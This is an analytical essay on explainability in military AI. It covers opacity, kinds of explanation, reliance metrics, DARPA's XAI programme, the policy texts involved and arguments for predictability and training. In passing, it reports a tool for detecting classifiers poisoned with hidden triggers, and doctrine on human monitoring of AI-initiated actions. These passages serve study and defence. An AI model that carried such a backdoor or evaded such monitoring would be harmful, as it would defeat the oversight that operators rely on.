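# Limited explainability in military AI and its effects on human-machine interaction

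## What explainability means and how soldiers work with AI

Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain a system's outputs in terms a given person can understand and use. It became a military concern when armed forces began to adopt machine learning, in which a program derives its settings from example data instead of following an engineer's instructions. Such software often performs well, but often nobody can trace how it produced a particular output from its input. Military staff still have to decide whether to accept, question or overrule that output.

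Military AI includes more than weapons. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) described military uses of AI in supply chains, predictive maintenance, drones and cybersecurity. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, expects forces to add AI to existing equipment more often than they field it as a standalone system. The law still lags behind the technology. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), written by a participant after a US Cyber Command legal conference, opens with the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

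Three invented cases show what people working with military AI need to know. An analyst in a military network centre sees an alert because software has scored the traffic from a maintenance laptop at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means an intrusion is more likely. To decide whether to cut the laptop off or dismiss the alert, she needs to know which activity raised the score and whether somebody had an innocent reason for it. At a depot, a planner who ordered 12 hydraulic pumps last year reads a recommendation to order 40. He needs to know what demand the forecast assumes and whether its data account for headquarters cancelling an exercise on Monday. In the third case, an operator watches a reconnaissance drone turn off its planned route. She has seconds to find out what it will do next and whether she can still take control. The reason for the turn matters to her mostly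 because it helps her predict the drone's path, since a drone steering round a storm will return to its route but one following a false satellite signal will not.

The analyst wants evidence about something that has already happened, the planner wants assumptions he can check against what he knows, and the operator wants a forecast. An explanation that serves one of them may be useless to another, so the definition of explainability has to include "a given person".

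The drone in this example already runs AI in the sense of UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Aerial Ground And Maritime Systems Compendium 2023* (2023), which uses "autonomy" only for AI applied to a vehicle's navigation and object identification. Other vehicles are only AI-ready, meaning that their sensors, computing and interfaces allow engineers to add or replace AI functions later.

### Opacity and the words around it

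A system is opaque when its users, and often its makers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) traces this opacity to two sources.

One source is quantity. A planning program might have thirty thousand hand-written rules that call on one another. An engineer can read any single rule, but nobody can hold enough of them in mind to follow a whole calculation. The other source is learning. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's outputs fit the examples. Schraagen speaks of tens of millions of parameters in a deep neural network, the layered kind of model behind most image recognition, and large language models have far more. Usually no single parameter corresponds to anything a planner would recognise, such as flying hours or desert dust. An engineer with enough time could work through the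 thirty thousand rules, but time alone does not help with the parameters because they are not written as readable rules.

Users may also be unable to see how a model works because the supplier keeps it secret, even if the model itself is readable. In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025), Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which is what a force's own operators can know about a system, from external transparency, which is what a state reveals to allies, rivals or the public. Declassifying an opaque model would improve external transparency but would not help operators understand the model.

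Writers use explainability and related terms differently, which causes confusion. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) uses interpretability to mean whether a person gets understandable outputs and enough data to predict an outcome, and explainability to refer to the system's internal logic. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) link interpretability to "how" a model reached a decision and explainability to "why". Schraagen calls a model transparent if people can understand it without further explanation, while Marijan uses transparency as an umbrella term for explainability, interpretability, predictability and reliability. A ministry that promises transparency may therefore mean readable code, a briefing for operators, or test results for its allies.

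A system can be interpretable and predictable but unreliable. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its workings directly. One example is a depot rule that orders ten air filters whenever stock falls below five. Anyone can read the rule, and anyone with access to the stock figures can predict its next order. But once the unit moves to a desert where filters clog three times as fast, the rule becomes unreliable, meaning it will often give the wrong result.

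Predictability is how well a user can foresee what a system will do in given conditions, with or without knowing why. Wood's examples include close-in weapon systems, automatic guns that defend ships against missiles and rely mainly on an incoming object's speed and heading. A sailor who has learned when such a gun fires, and when it should stay off, can use it safely without being able to explain its calculations. Schraagen cites two of these systems, Goalkeeper and Phalanx, as examples of autonomous weapons that contain no AI.

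A system can also perform well and still be opaque. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, AI pilots reliably beat humans in several areas. Wood thinks it almost certain that some of their decisions are opaque. A system can be predictable without being reliable. A drone that loses its position every time it crosses open water is unreliable there, but its operator can anticipate the failure and plan around it.

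The words "in given conditions" matter because the conditions themselves may not be known in advance. Wood quotes an example from Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), in which a drone maps a network of tunnels. Even if its makers have tested it thoroughly, nobody can list its movements in advance, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. A commander can, however, reasonably ask whether the operator could foresee how the drone would respond to a blocked passage or a lost signal.

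### Kinds of explanation

When a model is too complex to read, engineers can use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. DARPA's explainable AI programme did much to make this research visible. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, built several kinds of post-hoc explanation into one tool for people who audit intrusion alerts from drone networks, and matched each kind to a question an auditor might ask.

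To answer "why did this alert come up?", they used feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. In the laptop case, the inputs might be the hour of the login and the volume of data leaving the network. Puscas describes LIME, a popular method for computing these scores, which slightly alters the inputs of a single case and records how the output changes.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the result to change. The analyst might read that the software would have classed the traffic as normal if the transfer had stayed under two gigabytes. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the search for such changes to values that can occur in practice. They warned users to treat the result as diagnosis, not advice, since many of the inputs describe traffic already recorded. Their what-if tool lets the user change a value and see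 how the score responds. The planner could use such a tool to remove the cancelled exercise from the forecast and see whether the order for 40 pumps shrinks.

Explanations can also be rules. If the model is itself a short list of rules, the explanation is the rule it applied. For an opaque model, engineers can train a surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree, to imitate the opaque model's outputs. They then show the user the tree. Marijan stresses that the tree is only an approximation, and some critics say it gives people an "ersatz understanding". A planner who reads "more than 300 flying hours and a desert posting, so order 40" is reading the surrogate's rule, and the original model may have calculated 40 in a different way.

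Example-based explanation shows past cases alongside the present one. The analyst might see the three earlier alerts that the model computes as most similar to this one, with a note that two were real intrusions. People find such comparisons natural, but they have to work out for themselves how the cases are alike, and the similarity may be trivial.

The newest kind of explanation is text written by a language model. It comes in two forms that look alike on a screen. In the first, used in the tool from Nguyen and colleagues, a language model matched the user's question to one of the methods above, ran that method and summarised the result, so the text was based on a calculation. The second appears in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), where participants judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. One group saw explanations written by ChatGPT. The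 prompt already contained the verdict and asked for reasons in fewer than 50 words, so it would produce reasons for whichever verdict it contained.

The two differ in faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. Fluent prose is not evidence of faithfulness, and an unfaithful explanation can mislead. Nguyen and colleagues checked their attributions by replacing the inputs that had been assigned the largest shares and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. Replacing an input that drove the model's confidence should lower it.

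### A worked attribution

Nguyen and colleagues computed their attributions with a version of the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a group among its members. In an attribution the members are the model's inputs, or features, and the gain is the rise in the score. The share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

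*N* is the full set of *n* features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when the model has only the features in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when *i* joins the group. The fraction weights the groups so that the sum is the average change over all the orders in which the features could be added.

Suppose the laptop alert depends on two features, a login at three in the morning (A) and a large outgoing transfer (B). With neither feature, the score is 0.10, the model's baseline for traffic it has no information about. The score is 0.40 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone, and 0.90 with both.

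If A is added first, the score goes from 0.10 to 0.40, a rise of 0.30. If A is added after B, the score goes from 0.30 to 0.90, a rise of 0.60. A's share is the average of these rises, 0.45. The two rises for B are 0.20 and 0.50, so its share is 0.35. The shares sum to 0.80, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The method guarantees this match for any number of features, which is a large part of its appeal.

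An analyst who sees only the shares of 0.45 and 0.35 cannot tell how much of the score came from the combination of A and B. Of the total of 0.80, A alone adds 0.30 and B alone adds 0.20. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. The number of possible groups also doubles with every added feature, so 20 features already make more than a million, and software has to take shortcuts or exploit the structure of the model. Most models cannot run with a blank input, so an engineer has to choose what to substitute for a missing feature, and a different choice can give different shares.

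The attribution does not show whether the alert is true. An intruder may have logged in at 3 a.m. and copied files, or a technician on the night shift may have run a backup. The model receives the same inputs in both cases, so it produces the same score of 0.90 and the same attributions of 0.45 and 0.35. The attribution can help the analyst decide what to look up, but to tell the two cases apart she has to check a source outside the model, such as the duty roster.

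### In, on and off the loop

An explanation can help with a decision only if a person is able to make that decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person can override it. With a human off the loop, nobody takes part while the system runs. (Wood defines the first category more broadly, to include any system whose functions a person partly controls.) The analyst is in the loop if the laptop stays connected until she decides. She is on the loop if the software disconnects it at once and she can reconnect it. The drone operator starts on the loop, but if jamming cuts the radio connection, he is off the loop and any explanation has to wait for the debriefing. Schraagen gives such communication failures as one reason for putting AI on these vehicles.

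These labels describe formal arrangements, which can work less well in practice. In 2003 a US Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Its operators were on the loop because they had a veto, but Puscas notes that they had ten seconds to use it, with confusing displays and too little training for the task.

Policies tend to require human judgement or oversight without specifying where in the loop the person must be. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight". Neither phrase specifies whether a person must approve each action. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukraine has made significant progress towards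 partial autonomy, especially in aerial systems, but that human oversight remains critical in decisions to engage.

Human-machine teaming is the wider term for organising people and machines to do a task together, including the training, the interface and the division of work. Wood applies it to every military technology, even the rifle. On this view, an explanation is one part of the interface and competes with everything else on the screen for the operator's attention.

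### Two ways to rely badly, and how to count them

People can rely on a system too little or too much. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting a system that would have been right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Nguyen and colleagues describe both in drone operations: a pilot who disregards a valid jamming alert may lose the aircraft, and one who accepts a false alert may abort a mission unnecessarily.

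The second failure can happen without machine learning. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for a fighter. Puscas attributes this to a poorly designed display, which gave the impression that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and to overconfidence in Aegis, which kept the crew from challenging the identification.

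Appropriate reliance lies between the two failures and means following the system when it is right and one's own judgement when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition with two parts, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and the ability to act on the difference. The second part matters in a military setting because someone may suspect an error but lack the time or authority to overrule the system.

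Counting how often people follow correct advice and ignore incorrect advice is not enough to measure appropriate reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that someone who agrees with good advice may have recognised it as good, or may have reached the same answer alone. Experimenters therefore ask for a first judgement, show the advice, then ask for a final judgement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the first judgement and the advice differ, because only these show what the person does with the advice.

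Two ratios, which Schemmer and colleagues devised, cover those cases. Relative positive AI reliance, or RAIR, takes the cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the advice right, and gives the share in which the person switched. Relative positive self-reliance, or RSR, takes the cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm. Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose that the analyst works through 20 alerts and labels each one an intrusion or a false alarm:

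| Her first judgement | The software's verdict | Alerts | Right after seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

Her RAIR is 3 out of 5, or 0.60, and her RSR is 1 out of 4, or 0.25. She had 13 alerts right before she saw the software's verdicts and still has 13 right afterwards, because the verdicts led her to correct three errors and abandon three correct judgements. Her final answers match the verdicts on 17 of 20 alerts. A manager who looked only at that 85 per cent agreement would conclude that she and the software worked well together.

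The methods treat the two alerts in the last row differently. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes an older scheme that counts them as over-reliance. RAIR and RSR exclude them because she was wrong before the software had any influence. Both ratios have a weakness, though, because they are often based on very few cases. Here, one more alert on which she held firm would have doubled her RSR.

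Nguyen and colleagues used both ratios with 57 participants, each of whom audited 20 alerts. The software was right on 14 and wrong on six. Average RAIR was 0.35 in the group without explanations, 0.50 in the group with a dashboard of explanations and 0.48 in the group that could question a chat interface. Average RSR fell from 0.57 without explanations to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chat. Accuracy still rose, from 0.62 without explanations to 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chat, but the chat group did barely better than the 0.70 a participant would have scored by accepting all 20 verdicts. The participants had some background in AI and were auditing past incidents, and each person's RSR rests on six alerts at most. Even so, the fall in self-reliance is large, and it isn't visible from the accuracy figures alone.

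## The case that missing explanations hold back human-machine interaction

Those who see missing explanations as the main barrier usually start from accountability. They argue that a person who will answer for an outcome must be able to judge the output that led to it, which requires reasons to think the output right or wrong. On this view, a bare output, such as a score of 0.90 or an order for 40 pumps, provides no such reasons, so the person has to guess and will sometimes reject good advice or approve bad advice.

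In a March 2026 speech reported by The New Indian Express, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, India's deputy chief of army staff for information systems and training, discussed systems that combine data from drones, satellites and ground sensors and recommend a strike within seconds. He said a commander who ignores the recommendation may lose the target and face questions later, but one who follows it and turns out to be wrong is still morally responsible, because the software "cannot provide a moral buffer". Shinghal wants commanders to know what data a system uses and how it reaches a decision.

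In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross also asked states to prohibit those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon whose effects users could explain afterwards but not predict would fall under the proposed ban, and arguably so would one whose effects they could predict but not explain.

### How far the argument holds

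Armed forces already hold people responsible for outcomes that depend on work they cannot check. A pilot relies on a mechanic's signature when she takes off, and nobody expects her to inspect the engine herself. Responsibility for AI can work in the same way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a policy that applies to all ministry staff, makes different people responsible for different contributions, such as the correctness of the training data, rather than leaving the operator solely responsible for how a system behaves. Under this arrangement, an operator might be responsible only for using the system in the conditions its approvers specified, which she can do without judging each output.

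A force that puts a person in the loop is asking her to judge whether the machine's recommendation is sound. If she cannot do this, her approval slows the system down and gives investigators someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't catch errors. This part of the argument is therefore strongest where a person must approve each action, and forces may be moving away from that arrangement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report from June 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice follows the doctrine, the person monitoring the system will have to judge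 a stream of actions instead of one recommendation, with less time to read the reasons for each.

The second step, that judging requires grounds, is hard to dispute, but those grounds can come from sources other than an explanation. The analyst with the suspicious laptop can call the technician. The UK policy calls for project teams to identify alternative sources of information wherever AI gives an operator advice. Shinghal's own example also depends on outside information. A sensor detects movement in an area that the system treats as containing only enemy troops, and the system recommends a strike without any data on a civilian evacuation under way there. The commander pauses and asks what information the system lacks. Even a perfect explanation of the recommendation would not mention the evacuation, but it could show that the recommendation rested on the assumption that everyone in the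 area was a soldier. The commander would then know to check that assumption with someone on the ground.

### A track record as grounds

The claim that an output without an explanation gives the user no grounds for trusting it is easier to dispute. If a system got 90 of its last 100 cases right, its next output is probably right too, and the user can see that without knowing how the system works. People trust thermometers on the same basis. The UK Ministry of Defence takes this position in its policy. It concedes that explaining an individual decision in human terms may be difficult or impossible, but holds that what matters is how well the system performs, so testing is critical. The next section covers Wood's objections to demands for explainability, which go further.

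Shinghal found a record of 90 per cent inadequate for lethal decisions, since the other 10 per cent "is too dangerous to be allowed to operate automatically". A commander can tell from the record how many errors to expect, but not which recommendations are wrong. If a system recommends 100 strikes and 90 of the recommendations are right, a reviewer who has only the record has no reason to treat any of them differently from the rest, and she will let ten errors through if she accepts them all.

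Now suppose each recommendation comes with an explanation. It leads the reviewer to overturn six of the ten wrong recommendations, but also three of the 90 right ones. She ends with 93 correct decisions. If she overturns the same six wrong ones and nine right ones, she ends with 87 and would have done better to accept everything. In general, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *h* the share of wrong ones she overturns, and *f* the share of right ones she overturns. If overturning a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, her accuracy is

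$$p(1-f)+(1-p)h$$

and it exceeds *p* only when

$$\frac{h}{f}>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a system's recommendations are right 90 per cent of the time, an operator must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one for her interventions to improve overall accuracy. At 70 per cent, a ratio of just over 2.3 is enough. Explanations can therefore help less as systems become more accurate, at least by this measure.

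However, this measure counts all errors equally, while commanders consider some worse than others. If approving a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as missing a right one, accepting all 100 recommendations causes 100 units of harm. The reviewer with only 87 correct decisions approves four wrong strikes and misses nine right ones, causing 49 units. Her explanations were therefore worth having even though they lowered her accuracy. The case for explanations is strongest where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal, as with strikes. For a planner ordering pumps, a shortage and a surplus may be about equally harmful.

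A system's record can also show how its accuracy varies with conditions. If it got 78 of 80 recommendations right by day and 12 of 20 right at night, the total is still 90 out of 100. A commander who knows the breakdown has good reason to check the night-time recommendations, even without an explanation of any output.

Even a detailed track record covers only the software and conditions that produced it. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) describe suppliers who sell "AI as a service" and update it continuously. They also note that in Ukraine an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures. An opponent who discovers what a system fails to detect will exploit that weakness more often, so a track record may be a poor guide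 three months later. The UK policy requires teams to test old and new behaviour after each update. A track record is a good reason to accept an output, but someone has to keep checking that it still applies.

The last step of the argument, that people make bad decisions when they cannot see the grounds for a machine's advice, is a claim about behaviour that only experiments can settle. Even if it is true, adding explanations would not necessarily correct both kinds of error. In the drone-alert study by Nguyen and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice but also more likely to abandon their own correct judgements.

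### The DARPA programme

DARPA built its explainable AI programme on the premise that the inability of autonomous systems to explain their decisions to users "will limit their effectiveness", according to the official synopsis in *XAI* (2022), a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. DARPA set out the programme's goals in 2016 and started work in May 2017, with a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30.

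In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the agency's definition of explainable AI as a system that can explain its rationale to a user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The last of these is predictability, so DARPA treated explanation and prediction as compatible and hoped that explanations would help people predict a system's behaviour.

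The programme was meant for two kinds of military user. One was an intelligence analyst whose software searches large collections of data and recommends items to her. The software produces many false alarms, and she must decide which items to report or pursue. The other was an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions. Under the plan, he would review explanations after each mission to decide which tasks to delegate next time, so he did not need to read them while the vehicle was moving.

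Eleven teams built systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write that all the builders faced the same tension, since the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain. Some teams altered deep networks to learn features people could recognise. Others worked on models with a more readable structure or built surrogates for opaque ones. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The plan was to compare people working with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a baseline system that could not give explanations. The measures covered satisfaction, understanding of the system, trust and task performance, which let the evaluators check whether the explanations people liked also helped them.

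In July 2021, DARPA's Matt Turek presented lessons from user studies with 12,700 participants in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for them to help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

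That last finding is the programme's best support for the accountability argument, because wrong outputs are the ones a responsible person most needs to catch. But it is hard to reconcile with the fall in self-reliance that Nguyen and colleagues measured. Turek's slides list the findings without effect sizes, and about 10,800 of the participants did the experiments unsupervised on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants' preference for explanations does not show that explanations improve decisions.

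*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that illustrates how explanations might help. In a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II, players defended a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three attackers, and could hand one group to an AI helper. The helper was useful in some situations and harmful in others, so players benefited from learning when to use it. They scored points for surviving marines and for the condition of a supply depot. The researchers recorded how each player did alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations of its past moves.

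After the explanations, players understood the helper better and scored higher with it. The team found no significant improvement without the explanations, so practice is a less likely cause of the gain. Players had arrived with firm and often wrong ideas about game AI, after 50 to 100 hours of StarCraft II. They studied the explanations as replays between games, because the helper was too complex to explain in real time. An earlier, more elaborate version of the helper had failed because nobody without a background in AI could learn its behaviour in the hour available. The explanations worked as training in when to delegate, and players had nothing to read at the moment of decision.

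### Failures that nobody can trace

Explanations may also matter to the people who repair a system. Goussac and Boulanin point out that engineers struggle to locate the source of a failure if they don't know how the system got from input to output. Suppose the reconnaissance drone leaves its route on three flights and its maintainers can't find out why. They can ground it or keep it away from certain areas, but they can't fix the fault, and its operators have to plan for it to leave its route again.

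Druce and colleagues found such a fault by accident. They had trained an AI player for Amidar, a 1980s arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. It regularly finished most or all of the first level, and it appeared to dodge enemies by turning into side streets at the last moment. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there", but their explanation software produced nothing sensible. After much debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was in the player rather than the software.

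Druce and colleagues then changed the game by removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, and moving the player to other positions. None of this should have made the game harder, but the AI's scores collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule for avoiding anything. They compare it to an actor who leaves the room because it is in the script and would not know what to do in another scene.

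High scores had hidden the fault, which is a reason not to rely on a track record from familiar conditions. But the failed explanations only raised the suspicion, which varied tests then confirmed. A team that had varied the board from the start would probably have found the fault without explanation software. The diagnosis did suggest more varied training as a remedy. After training on 10,000 variants of the game CoinRun, one learning method coped with 90 per cent of new variants, and the method behind the Amidar player coped with 80 per cent.

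Turek gives two more examples of explanation as an engineering tool. One technique checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence that it used in training, and corrects the classification if not. It raised accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. The other helps a person detect whether someone has poisoned a classifier by planting a hidden trigger that makes it give wrong answers. In September 2020, a person with that tool did better than the automated detectors of the time working alone. Both techniques benefit engineers first, and help operators only indirectly by giving them a system with fewer faults.

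### What official texts require

Official documents often use the language of explainability for duties that do not require anyone to explain an output. These include duties to record how a system was developed, to test how well it works, and to train its users. A force could meet all three and still give the analyst only a score of 0.90, with no explanation of it.

Goussac and Boulanin compared nine national and international statements of principle on military AI from 2019 to 2025. Eight included traceability, explainability or understanding. They read this as calling for transparent development methods, auditable design procedures, thorough documentation, and training that reduces automation bias. NATO's principle of "explainability and traceability" similarly calls for AI applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent, and lists review methods, sources and procedures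 as ways to achieve this. It does not guarantee that an operator will be given the reasons for a particular output. These principles are political commitments, and Goussac and Boulanin stress how hard it is for procurement officials to turn them into measurable requirements.

Version 1.1 of the UK policy, from November 2024, is more precise. It distinguishes what project teams and their leaders "must" do from what they "should" do:

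| Duty | What the policy asks for | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Models that include appropriate explanations of their output and measures of uncertainty | should |
| Assess the need to understand | An analysis of how much each group that deals with the system needs to understand | must |
| Document | Information with every model for real-world use, so that people can judge its risks | must |
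| Test | A demonstration across the intended operating conditions, including realistic edge cases | must |
| Train | Appropriate training and supervision until staff are competent | must |

The policy's general principle is stronger than the first row because it requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand both systems and their outputs. But since the ministry accepts that some individual decisions cannot be explained, a team could satisfy the principle mainly through tests, records and training. The policy is unusually specific about training. It calls for users to practise with cases that strain human-machine teamwork and force them back on other ways of working, so that they learn how far to trust the system in each condition.

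The main US text on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. Goussac and Boulanin quote its requirement for "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing, and note that senior officials must approve systems before formal development and again before fielding. Those duties fall on developers, testers and officials. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but this could mean engineers at a test range or operators in the field. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to software that alerts analysts or produces forecasts for planners.

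American policy was still changing in late 2026. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes a June presidential memorandum that tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and orders updates to defence policy. In Edwards's summary, the memorandum's section on assurance calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not list explanation. A month later, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the department's definitions of autonomous weapons needed an update. The 2023 wording may since have been replaced.

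MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on a newer American rule about documenting AI use, which took effect on 8 September 2026 and applies only to software development. Teams that use AI to write or test software must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. An investigator could use the record to trace which model produced a faulty piece of code, but it would not show why the model wrote the code that way.

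The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international expert body, published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. Goussac and Boulanin cite the report as a sign of growing agreement that states should now put their principles into practice. The report is guidance for states, so an operator could not invoke it to demand an explanation. Treaty law does not give operators a right to an explanation either. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. Reviewers may need to understand a system to do this, but the duty is to assess the weapon's legality, and some military AI is not a weapon.

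### Secrecy, ownership and contracts

A supplier can keep even a readable model secret, and whether it can do so often depends on the contract. The depot in the earlier example might subscribe to a forecasting service that provides a number for each part and a monthly accuracy figure, but no right to see the method. A contract clause granting that right would help the planner in this case, while research on explaining neural networks would not.

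Goussac and Boulanin identify commercial sensitivities as a limit on transparency, and point to two stages at which a military can address it. Before inviting bids, it can set explicit requirements for suppliers, which may be difficult to add later. At the contract stage, it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for failures. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish concrete expectations for suppliers, such as acceptable error rates and the documents a supplier must hand over.

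The UK policy has similar but less strict provisions. Contracts "should consider" access to data and algorithms as well as to the finished models, which leaves a team free to decide that access costs too much. They should also address people's need to understand the AI. The policy directs teams to check whether foreign export controls would restrict the ministry's freedom to maintain, modify or operate what it buys. Shinghal raised the same concern, arguing that a force needs control over its data, models, networks and hardware because otherwise "the commander cannot have trust in the system". Such control would let Indian engineers inspect and retrain a model, but it would not make a large neural network understandable.

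Secrecy within the force can also limit who sees an explanation. Under the UK policy, a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. An explanation that reveals which inputs mattered may disclose some of that data, so an analyst could be cleared to see an alert but not the reasons for it. The policy requires teams to consider security, privacy and intellectual property when they help people understand a system. Where they have good reason to withhold full visibility, they should find another way to provide enough understanding. The policy leaves the method to them, and test results or training would be obvious options.

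Pressure to buy quickly makes all of this harder. Under the Replicator initiative of August 2023, the Pentagon aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, through a form of agreement that avoids the usual acquisition regulations. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI is supposed to work on such short timelines. In Ukraine, units can order directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and surveillance systems, which leaves them badly placed to negotiate access to a supplier's training data. Goussac and Boulanin report that these products must pass a legal and ethical review, though few details of it are public.

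Independent testing can make up for part of the missing access. In November 2025 the UK launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which measures models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states need this kind of testing capacity, in-house or through trusted outsiders, because they cannot treat a supplier's assurance as verification. Good test results would give the ministry grounds for buying a model, but the analyst who later receives an alert from it would still have to work out whether that alert was an error.

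It is unknown how often contracts prevent a force from examining the inner workings of its own systems. Goussac and Boulanin discuss the problem in general terms and name no contract that denied a force access. They also exclude logistics from their definition of military AI, so their findings apply directly to cyber tools and drones but only by analogy to logistics systems. The UK policy does include logistics planning. The American instruction of September 2026 requires suppliers of approved AI services to let designated authorities audit and monitor how developers use them, which shows that a buyer can make access a condition of business. That right covers the use of the service but not the workings of the model.

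## The case that predictability and training matter more

Wood, a philosopher, argues in a 2024 article that to use a system responsibly, a soldier needs to foresee what it will do, and that she learns this more by training with it than by reading explanations. He thinks engineers should have explanations wherever possible, but warns forces not to expect much from them in combat. He assumes that forces act in good faith, which includes checking that new weapons are lawful and setting targeting software to hold fire in doubtful cases, even if it then misses some real targets.

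### Wood's argument

Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so explainable AI does not apply to them. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radio signals typical of radar stations and jammers, and some anti-tank munitions find heavy vehicles by sound, ground vibration or radar. A soldier can safely use these weapons, and the automatic guns that defend ships, if she knows when they work, though Wood grants that knowing why they work might help her learn this faster. These weapons provide little evidence about opaque AI, but if forces already use them responsibly, responsible use does not always require an explanation.

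Other systems use AI that is simple enough to understand, and some use opaque AI in roles where Wood thinks the opacity does little harm. He considers a mistaken target unlikely in a dogfight between jets, so it matters less that nobody can trace why the AI made a particular manoeuvre. This reasoning depends on the fight staying clear of civilian traffic.

When a system with opaque AI runs without human oversight, nobody can read an explanation while it operates. The operator could study explanations before launch, but Wood doubts that this would help. The software's output may depend on the angle of approach, the temperature, the light and other factors, and nobody knows in advance which combination the system will encounter. Ten factors with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations. A list of explanations for all of them would be too long to use, and a shorter list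 might leave out the case that matters.

This objection applies to explanations of individual outputs, but a general description of a model's weaknesses can be short. An operator who reads that the target-recognition software relies on a vehicle's outline, and fails when snow changes that outline, can decide not to launch after a snowfall. Wood could count reading such a description as training, in which case both views support giving operators the same briefing.

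Where a person can approve or override the system, someone can use an explanation, but Wood argues that it will be either too short or too long. An explanation short enough for combat leaves out subtle factors, perhaps including the one that the system has misjudged. It can also mislead. Wood cites software that produced similar heat maps for a husky and a flute. A fuller explanation takes too long to read and may require a computer scientist's training. The Patriot crews of 2003 had ten seconds to use their veto. At about 240 words a minute, reading just 40 words would take all ten seconds and leave no time to act.

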